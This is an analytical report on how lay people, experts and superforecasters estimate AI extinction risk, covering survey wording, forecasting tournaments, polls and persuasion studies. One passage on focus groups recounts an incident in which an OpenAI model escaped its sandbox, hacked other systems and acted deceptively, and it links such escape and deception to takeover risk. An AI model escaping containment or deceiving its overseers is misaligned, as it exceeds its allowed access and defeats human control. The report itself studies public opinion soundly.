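Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the second method on superforecasters or experts, and no comparable test on either group seems to have appeared since. Wording also affects AI researchers' forecasts, but that doesn't show how they would respond to this format. A researcher at the institute expected a smaller effect on experts because most of them had already formed views on these risks. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could matter. If an expert's estimate of 3% fell by a factor of only 1,000, it would become about 1 in 33,000.

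This uncertainty weakens any comparison between expert and lay percentages. Answering in percentages may have led both groups to make the same error, so the graduates' 2% could be wrong even though it is close to the experts' 3%.

The institute has been looking for better methods. In 2023 Morris described plans to test whether top forecasters give consistent answers about tiny probabilities and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the true odds. The institute also wanted to try asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

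Morris also discusses the view of some advocates of precaution that if forecasters can't distinguish a 0.001% risk from a 0.000001% one, society should for now treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. But people may be much more likely to exaggerate a tiny risk than to understate it. If so, this rule would build their exaggeration into policy.

By the 2024 interview, Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading an experiment on questions with known answers. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produced more accurate forecasts than others. Karger demonstrated the idea on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. She first guessed that the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, and Karger put the true figure at about 1 in 50,000. The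 example made her estimate higher and more accurate, so examples don't always push people toward tiny numbers.

Other research offers little help with such small chances. *Analyzing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact* (2024) examines experiments on the error of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, and finds almost no data on events with a probability below 10%.

### Numeracy and better formats

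Some people may not have noticed that their two answers conflicted. *General Performance on a Numeracy Scale Among Highly Educated Samples* (Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer, 2001) tested numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. Most participants had been to college, yet only about a fifth could convert a 1-in-1,000 chance into a percentage (0.1%). The graduates in the AI survey would have needed the same skill to compare their two answers.

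People with low numeracy can still make some use of probabilities. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes weather experiments in which ordinary people made better decisions when given probabilities. It also reports mixed evidence on how best to express them. Earlier research favored frequencies, such as "1 time in 10", but a 2009 study by Joslyn and Nichols found that people understood "10% chance" better.

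In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who read only verbal descriptions of a risk gave higher and less accurate estimates than people who also saw numbers, especially when the risk was small. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which has an interest in predicting mass killings, describes research in which rounding geopolitical forecasts into a few broad categories made them less accurate, especially for very rare events.

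Changing the format can also introduce a new bias. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports that people saw the same risk as considerably higher when they read it as "1 in x" than when they read it as a percentage. This is compatible with the AI result, where "1 in X" produced much lower estimates, because people in the AI study had to supply the number themselves. If "1 in 1,000" sounds alarming, someone who wants to say that a risk is slight will choose a much larger X.

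*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends giving the same figure in several formats. It also suggests using frequencies for risks below 1%, to avoid decimals. This is good advice for a vaccine, where the communicator has a reliable figure. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* adds that a probability is clearer when people know what group it refers to, such as "10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes". Human extinction has no such group, because there is only one humanity. A better format can help voters understand an expert's estimate, but not decide which expert to believe.

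### Ballots that ask for numbers and ballots that ask for choices

These results are a strong reason not to base policy directly on the public's probability estimates, because the officials who design the questionnaire would effectively decide the result. Suppose a law banned any AI system with more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing extinction, and officials used the median public estimate. An estimate of 2% would be 200 times the limit, while an estimate of 1 in 30 million would be 3,000 times smaller than the limit.

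Asking people to compare risks makes better use of what they know than asking them for numerical estimates. In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman had about 3,000 Americans compare 100 life-threatening risks in pairs. Their judgments of which risks killed more people correlated 0.82 with actual deaths. The result shows that people can rank risks well even when their numerical estimates are poor, but not that they could rank AI correctly, because the risks in the study had a track record.

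People's choices can also show whether they know where effort would help. In 2025 Griffiths and colleagues had 2,072 participants divide resources among several threats to humanity. Humanity has to survive every threat, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. If the chances for two threats are 50% and 90%, the overall chance is 45%. Adding ten percentage points to the first raises it to 54%, while adding ten to the second raises it to 50%. Participants responded appropriately to how much spending could reduce each risk, although their decisions were more conservative than the best ones.

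But a yes-or-no vote still depends on probability. Suppose a voter believes that banning a system would cause a million deaths by delaying new medicines. If she counts only people alive today, the ban saves lives on balance when it prevents a greater than 1 in 8,000 chance of extinction. She should vote for the ban if she thinks that chance is 2%, and against it if she thinks it is 1 in 30 million. She needs to know whether the chance is above or below 1 in 8,000, but not its exact value.

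The wording of a choice can also change votes. Slovic and colleagues asked students about a vaccine that would cut their risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. When students were told that the vaccine protected half the people who took it, 40% said they would get it. When they were told that it gave complete protection against one of two equally common strains and none against the other, 57% said they would. Similarly, a ballot measure presented as eliminating one kind of AI disaster could win more votes than one presented as reducing the total risk by the same amount.

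## Tests of lay and expert accuracy against known outcomes

Researchers can check estimates of deaths against health statistics, but they have rarely compared experts with lay people this way. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared the two groups. They found little evidence that experts judge risks more accurately than lay people, or even differently.

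The studies comparing lay and expert accuracy are too weak to show that the two groups are equally accurate. The early studies had flawed methods, and in the later ones the experts differed from the lay people in social background. If most of the experts in a study are men, for example, and men tend to rate risks lower than women do, a gap between the groups may be due to gender rather than expertise.

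Only one earlier study had checked both groups against real death rates. In 1985 Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported that 15 experts from mixed fields came closer to the true figures than lay volunteers did. But participants had rated "risk", which lay people take to mean more than deaths, so the lay volunteers could do badly on this test without being wrong about death rates.

### Underwriters and students

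In *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements of risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) avoided this problem by asking directly about the chance of death. Their experts were underwriters, who decide whom an insurance company will cover and at what price, and their lay participants were university students.

Both groups estimated two probabilities for a set of life-threatening conditions. The marginal probability is the chance that a person dies of the condition, and the conditional probability is the chance that someone who has the condition dies of it. If 1,000 people in a town of 100,000 catch a disease and 20 of them die, the marginal probability is 0.02% and the conditional probability is 2%. A rare disease can have a low marginal probability and still kill nearly everyone who gets it.

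The underwriters did only slightly better on several measures. Both groups overestimated both kinds of probability and underestimated how much the conditions differed. Someone would be making the second mistake if they thought one disease killed 50 times as many people as another when it killed 1,000 times as many. But both groups ranked the conditions well.

The underwriters' small lead over the students is surprising, because their job involves judging such risks. It may understate the practical value of expertise, since underwriters at work can look up death rates. The students may also have been better at the task than the average voter. Still, the result suggests that experts who rely on their own judgment are prone to some of the same errors as everyone else.

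### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

People estimating the risk of human extinction have no past cases to learn from, unlike underwriters, who can study past deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament ran alongside the survey that asked for "1 in X" answers. The tournament examined what 169 participants thought of such risks and whether they could persuade each other. They were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers to humanity.

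The tournament ran from June to October and had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's arguments, and its members could revise their forecasts again.

The institute offered rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that helped others forecast better. It couldn't pay people for being right about 2100, so for distant questions it rewarded those who best predicted what other participants would say. This gave people a reason to understand the opposing view, although someone can predict an opinion well without knowing whether it is true.

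Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the typical answers for all causes combined. The table also includes figures for extinction caused by AI. A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than 10% of humanity.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
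| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' figure for AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Members of each group also disagreed widely with one another, which the medians don't show. Nearly all of the 29 AI experts gave answers between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

Few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they had been looking for evidence that confirmed their views. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were.

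Some participants gave more ordinary explanations in comments on the institute's announcement. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details in the meantime. Another wanted calls because written comment threads seemed a poor way to explore such complicated disagreements.

The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members worry about extinction from AI. A commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 3% figure therefore comes from experts who were willing to spend months on this subject, and other experts might have given a lower one.

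### How the early forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the tournament's forecasts with what happened. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Those 38 questions covered AI, nuclear and biological weapons, and climate technology.

Experts answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart (a measure of how widely individual scores are spread), a difference that could be due to chance. The educated members of the public whom the institute also surveyed did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would make them less accurate than about 97% of tournament participants.

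This is the clearest evidence that lay people are worse at forecasting, and college graduates may well forecast better than the public as a whole. But the comparison doesn't isolate ability, because the tournament participants had months to research the questions, read each other's arguments and revise their answers, while the public answered a survey. Some of the gap probably comes from that extra time and effort. A citizens' assembly could partly provide for both, but a referendum mostly could not.

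Neither the experts nor the superforecasters predicted AI progress well. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
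| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Forecasters often use the Brier score to measure how far off such answers are:

score = (probability given − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 8.6% scores about 0.84 and a forecast of 2.3% scores about 0.95. Someone who knew nothing about AI and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

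The same superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected more technological change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. That helps explain why the two groups were similarly accurate overall.

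Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no disaster will look accurate until a disaster happens, so this result is a poor reason to rely on such rules for catastrophic risks.

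Combining forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, because individual errors partly cancel out. There was weak evidence that the median was more accurate than assuming no change, but it was not more accurate than assuming that trends would continue.

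### Why accuracy didn't settle the dispute about extinction

The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants did not lean clearly toward high or low estimates of extinction. The institute had hoped to use the early results to decide whose views about the distant future to trust. Low estimates of extinction would have been more credible if the people who were right about 2024 had mostly given them.

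The public's poor score on the early questions gives no direct reason to think its 2% estimate for human extinction from AI is too high or too low. Similarly, the good scores of the experts and superforecasters don't support their estimates of 3% and 0.38%, respectively.

Anyone who wants to use forecasting accuracy as evidence about extinction needs some sign that the two are related, and the tournament didn't provide one. It also didn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions. Nearly all participants were fairly good forecasters, and comparing good forecasters with slightly better ones may hide a relationship that would appear across a wider range of ability. Thirty-eight questions also give only a rough measure of anyone's skill.

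Waiting won't help much. As Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, observes, the usual way to test a forecast is to set a deadline and wait, which is hardly satisfactory when the prediction is that everyone will die. Survival would tell us surprisingly little too. Suppose a woman in 2026 thinks that 3% and 0.38% are equally likely to be the right figure for AI extinction by 2100. If humanity survives, her confidence in the lower figure should rise from 50% to only 50.7%:

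0.9962 ÷ (0.9962 + 0.97) ≈ 0.507

Survival was very likely on either view, so seeing it happen barely favors one over the other.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that superforecasters became famous through tournaments on events that question writers had judged 10% to 90% likely, such as the fall of a government within the year. Philip Tetlock, who led that research, and his coauthors accept that there are good statistical reasons to expect its methods to help less as events become rarer. They write that it may take centuries to learn who gives accurate probabilities for the rarest events.

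### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute has since started a survey that checks forecasts about AI more often. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. About 1,400 members of the public take part, many of whom were unusually engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weights the public's answers to match the US population.

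From the start, the experts expected much faster AI progress than the public did. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the gap remained in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026. Respondents forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The public's median answer was 2037, the experts' was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028.

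The public's average rating also changed least. In 2025, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, and many rated it again nine months later. The average rose by 0.39 points among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public, whose initial average was the lowest.

AI progress has mostly outpaced the slower forecasts. In the same wave, the panelists predicted how long a task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median answers were 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. A model from Anthropic reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

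In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) checked a wider set of predictions. Todd, who is on the panel, forecast in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most panelists expected, but AI reached 94% by September. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that experts underestimated it less. Todd had argued publicly for rapid progress, so he had a reason to notice underestimates, but he also reports that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

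The largest surprise was in mathematics. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a $1 million reward. If the chance was the same each year, that implies about a 6% chance in the first year. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the problems, which its AI agents had found. One event isn't enough to show that 6% was wrong, but it fits the pattern of experts expecting progress later than it came.

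### Forecasts of harm

People who expect AI to progress slowly could be too calm about its dangers. In the ninth wave, panelists estimated the chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

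On the American question, the public was less worried than the experts, whereas in the German survey it thought AI was more likely to escape human control than the experts did. The two results come from different countries, and the American question described a specific, fairly modest disaster, while the German one described a dramatic but vague one. Still, the 35% figure is evidence against the view that the public exaggerates every danger from AI.

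The panel's experts also gave separate forecasts for different speeds of AI progress. Their median chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 is 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. So someone who accepts both figures, but had been too confident that progress would be slow, should now think a catastrophe more likely. However, nobody has tested these figures, and someone who thinks that even very capable AI would be easy to control can admit to misjudging its progress without changing their mind about the danger.

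The choice of experts also matters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that this panel's experts, without assuming any particular speed of progress, put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 10%. That is half what the experts said in the 2022 tournament and close to what the superforecasters said then. Opinions may have changed in four years, but the newer panel also draws on a much broader range of professions. A lay estimate of 10% would match the newer panel's estimate but look complacent compared with that of the 2022 experts.

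The public also expects smaller benefits from rapid AI progress than experts do. In the tenth wave, in June and July 2026, the median expert predicted 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. The public also expected rapid progress to save lives, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the public's two forecasts were closer together. A voter who underestimates how powerful AI will become may therefore undervalue both the precautions and the technology, and it isn't clear how that would affect their vote.

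### Questions with earlier answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about the risk of extinction looked for questions, answerable by 2030, that would change their minds. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow this gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

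Smaller disasters may be more informative. Harford notes that people can observe an AI accident that kills a thousand people, and that they might learn something about the larger risks from such accidents. The panel was asked about one such smaller disaster, an event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Both experts and superforecasters saw a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031, assuming it happens by 2050 at all. AI systems will also compete to predict it, since they now rival the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a statistical tie between ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots.

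Even a forecaster who proved reliable on these questions could not say how cautious to be. Tetlock and colleagues compare the task to setting an alarm. A sensitive alarm catches more of the real threats but also goes off more often when there is no threat. They sketch the trade-off with rough figures from earlier tournaments on ordinary political events:

| Share of real events caught | False alarms: superforecasters | False alarms: regular forecasters |
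|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

The false-alarm figures are the share of non-events that would set off the alarm. At the first setting, superforecasters raise about half as many false alarms as regular forecasters. At the last setting, where the aim is to miss almost nothing, both groups raise the alarm nearly all the time, and the superforecasters lose most of their advantage. Tetlock and colleagues regard the choice of setting as a value judgment for policymakers, because it depends on how bad a missed catastrophe would be compared with a false alarm.

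## Opinion polls and persuasion studies on AI extinction

Opinion polls are the main evidence of what most voters think about AI and extinction, because forecasting panels include only people who have agreed to make predictions, and most voters never will. News reports usually treat these polls as a count of who wants regulation. The polls can also help assess the public's competence by showing whether people's answers are consistent and whether their opinions change for good reasons.

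### The autumn of 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports his claim that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes both Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate. On September 12 Amodei published his call for slower progress.

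The next day, the firm Public First began a three-day poll of 2,064 US adults for Politico. According to the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk, 26% saw a moderate one, and 22% saw a very small risk or none. On September 18, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

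Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 30, 2026, reports the highest figure, with 73% of Americans concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned).

Quinnipiac also found that 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. This is some evidence against the idea that people get their fears of AI from films, where the machines usually rebel. It also fits the German survey, in which experts and the public both saw more risk in criminal misuse than in AI escaping human control.

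### Whether September changed people's minds

The 73% looks like a jump because earlier polls found much less concern. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov repeated the question that November and again in the spring before Coxon resigned (YouGov, 2026).

| Date | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
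|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

A person can reasonably be concerned that AI *could* threaten human survival but not that it *will* end the human race. YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 18% chose in 2026, whereas only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. The questions must account for some, and perhaps most, of the 28-point difference between the two polls.

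YouGov's figures changed little over three years of rapid AI progress, though concern may have dipped in between. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that only 36% were concerned in a survey with the same wording at the end of 2024, a drop that is probably too large to be chance. AI had not become safer or less capable by then. The question first ran in the spring of 2023, when an open letter calling for a pause in AI development was in the news, so people may have worried less as the warnings faded from memory.

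Quinnipiac asked one question both before and after the September events. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. In September the figure was 53%. If talk of extinction had made people feel worse about AI in general, this figure should have risen. The question doesn't measure whether they changed their minds about extinction itself.

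### A vivid story that is also evidence

If the warnings did raise concern about extinction, one explanation is availability, since a researcher's dramatic resignation is easy to remember. But people also learned something new about what well-placed insiders believed, both from the resignation and from the executives' calls for a slowdown. Anyone who had assumed that AI's builders weren't worried had good reason to reconsider.

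Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August to test messages about AI risk. In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In the second round, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its sandbox (a closed test environment), hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of this incident, which is named after the AI company Hugging Face, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like fearmongering now seemed plausible to them.

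The availability heuristic predicts that people will judge a disaster more likely after hearing one memorable story, and participants did start mentioning *Terminator* and *2001*, though the script had also brought up Hollywood. But the story was also evidence, because an AI takeover would require a system to get past its controls and deceive people, and the story gave a small example of both. Anyone who had thought such behavior impossible was wrong and should have raised their estimate of the risk.

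The focus groups can't show whether people's concern rose by a sensible amount. The groups were small, the researchers also changed other parts of the script, and their aim was to find a persuasive argument for safety rules. A better test would be to ask the same people again a year later. If their concern fell although nobody had fixed the problem, as demand for earthquake insurance falls in the years after an earthquake, the vividness of the story probably mattered more than the evidence in it.

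### Concern, likelihood and numbers

People seem far less worried about AI when pollsters ask how likely extinction is, and even less worried when they have to weigh AI against other problems. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, and YouGov (2025) asked people to pick up to three likely causes of extinction.

| What people had to say | Date | Result |
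|---|---|---|
| Whether they were concerned that AI would end the human race | March–April 2026 | 45% at least somewhat concerned |
| Whether AI was likely to cause extinction | May–June 2026 | 27% likely |
| Which three causes of extinction were most likely | August 2025 | 16% included AI |
| Which two political issues mattered most to them | May–June 2026 | 6% included AI |

Over 90% of the voters who called extinction from AI likely did not put AI among their top two issues. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see an effect on their own lives. Some voters may also doubt that politicians can do anything about it. But many probably used "likely" loosely, since it is hard to believe that a quarter of American voters truly expect AI to kill everyone and still care more about other issues.

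Another YouGov survey supports that reading: 44% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25% said the same of an alien invasion. When people had to choose three causes of extinction in 2025, only 2% chose aliens. People asked about one threat at a time can easily agree that each is "somewhat likely", so it would help if pollsters included an absurd threat for comparison.

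Making people choose doesn't guarantee good answers either. In 2025, more people chose a meteor or asteroid (22%) than AI (16%). Yet even the superforecasters' estimate for AI was thousands of times higher than Ord's for asteroids and comets. If those estimates are even roughly right, many people are badly wrong about which risk is greater. Their skill at ranking familiar causes of death may not extend to disasters nobody has experienced.

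Two YouGov polls from 2026 show a smaller inconsistency. In one, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, while in the other, taken in the spring, 45% were concerned that AI would. The first figure should be at least as high as the second, because "a technology" includes AI as well as nuclear weapons. The four-point difference could be chance, but naming AI may have reminded people of a danger they didn't think of when asked the general question.

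Polls that ask people for a numerical probability of extinction can be accurately summarized in very different ways. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and adjusted the results to represent the population. The mean was 26% and the median was 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of the public would say exactly zero. Rethink Priorities recommends showing the full distribution of answers rather than a single figure.

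In its previous survey, which gave answer options in words and asked about shorter periods, 66% of the public called extinction from AI "not at all likely". Both the shorter periods and the habit of writing a small percentage to mean "unlikely" may explain some of the difference.

Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, compared the 2% estimate from college graduates surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute with the AI experts' 3%. He concluded that the public and the experts agree about AI but not about nuclear power, though he found the basis for their agreement unclear. Whether the public agrees with experts about AI depends on the survey used. The Rethink Priorities median for the same outcome and date would have made the public look five times as worried as the experts.

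The options offered also affect how people answer policy questions. When Politico's pollsters offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% wanted a pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. A yes-or-no referendum on a pause would force people who want a slowdown to choose a side, so a large vote for the pause could overstate support for one.

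### Extinction and nearer harms

Some critics fear that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. If so, voters might neglect real problems for speculative ones. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* summarizes three online experiments in which the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with more than 10,000 people in the US and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present threats, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

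The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more afraid of those risks but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which remained greater throughout. Polls fit this result. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 63% of Americans were very concerned about misleading deepfakes and 45% about AI replacing jobs, compared with 18% about the end of the human race. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers.

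Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against the idea that the public panics about one danger and forgets the others. It is less reassuring about how people form beliefs about extinction, because a few headlines increased their fear even though headlines contain little evidence. Readers may have taken the headlines as a sign that informed people were worried, or the idea of catastrophe may just have been fresh in their minds.

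Extinction also does badly as a reason to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, to find which would make people most likely to do something, such as sign a petition. Each of the 1,063 American participants saw four random messages at a time, 15 times over, and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction did worst.

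Trippenbach and colleagues explain this by people's reluctance to think about death and their trouble relating to a danger outside their experience. The test measured only which messages people preferred, so it can't confirm that explanation. Each theme had three messages, so one weak message could lower the theme's average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. People may also have passed over the extinction messages because a petition to a local representative seems more likely to protect jobs than to prevent extinction.

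The test took place in October 2025, eleven months before Coxon resigned, but it still suggests that a campaign for a public vote on AI would probably talk mostly about jobs and children, even if its organizers cared most about extinction. Voters might then approve strict rules without judging the catastrophic risk.

### An evening at Harvard

Headlines and short messages give people little to think about. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied what happens when people hear a longer case for AI extinction risk. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes.

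Before and after the event, audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Among the 89 people whose two answers the researchers could match, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The change in the median overstates the shift, because the median can only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. Of these people, 61% gave the same answer both times, and the mean rose by about 6 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

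| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described experts | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. This could be a sensible response, since they had heard the fewest of the arguments before, but gullible people would do the same. Newcomers' confidence also rose the most, although one evening with a single guest speaker leaves out many counterarguments. To tell learning from persuasion, researchers would need to randomly assign similar people to an equally skilled talk by a skeptic. If both talks moved their audiences equally in opposite directions, that would be a bad sign for a public debate on AI, because the result would depend on who spoke.

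These people were also not representative of the electorate. They chose to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and their starting median was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees are in the matched group. Some may have raised their answers because they had just heard Soares argue for a high number, though the survey was anonymous.

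### When distrust is a good guide

Almost nobody in that audience could check Soares's claims about future AI systems, and most voters can't check an AI company's claims either, so they have to decide whom to believe. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. Distrust can be a sound shortcut, depending on what the distrusted person is saying.

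Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's new system is dangerous. Its chief executive says it is safe. He would say so with 95% probability if it were safe, but he has a product to sell, so he would also say so with 90% probability if it were dangerous. His reassurance should lower her estimate only slightly, to about 9.5%:

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.095

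She is right to pay it almost no attention, and she needs no technical knowledge to see why.

A warning is different, because it seems to go against his interests. If executives give warnings 30% of the time when a system is dangerous and 10% of the time when it is safe, a warning should raise her estimate to 25%:

(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.25

But if executives would warn of doom whether or not the danger was real, just to make their products sound powerful, a warning should leave her estimate at 10%. In the Politico poll, 26% of Americans thought the warnings were marketing and about half thought AI leaders sincerely believed them, though a sincere warning can still be wrong.

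Coxon's warning is harder to dismiss as marketing because he gave up his job. It should still be discounted somewhat, because resignations make the news and the public therefore hears more from the most alarmed employees than from those who stay. Hubinger's estimate supports Coxon's view, but they worked at the same company and had probably heard many of the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers.

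Distrust of AI companies can also be a reason to think AI more dangerous, because safeguards are more likely to fail if the companies that build them are dishonest or careless. If people who distrust the companies are right, they have identified part of the risk. In a 2025 survey of five countries that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

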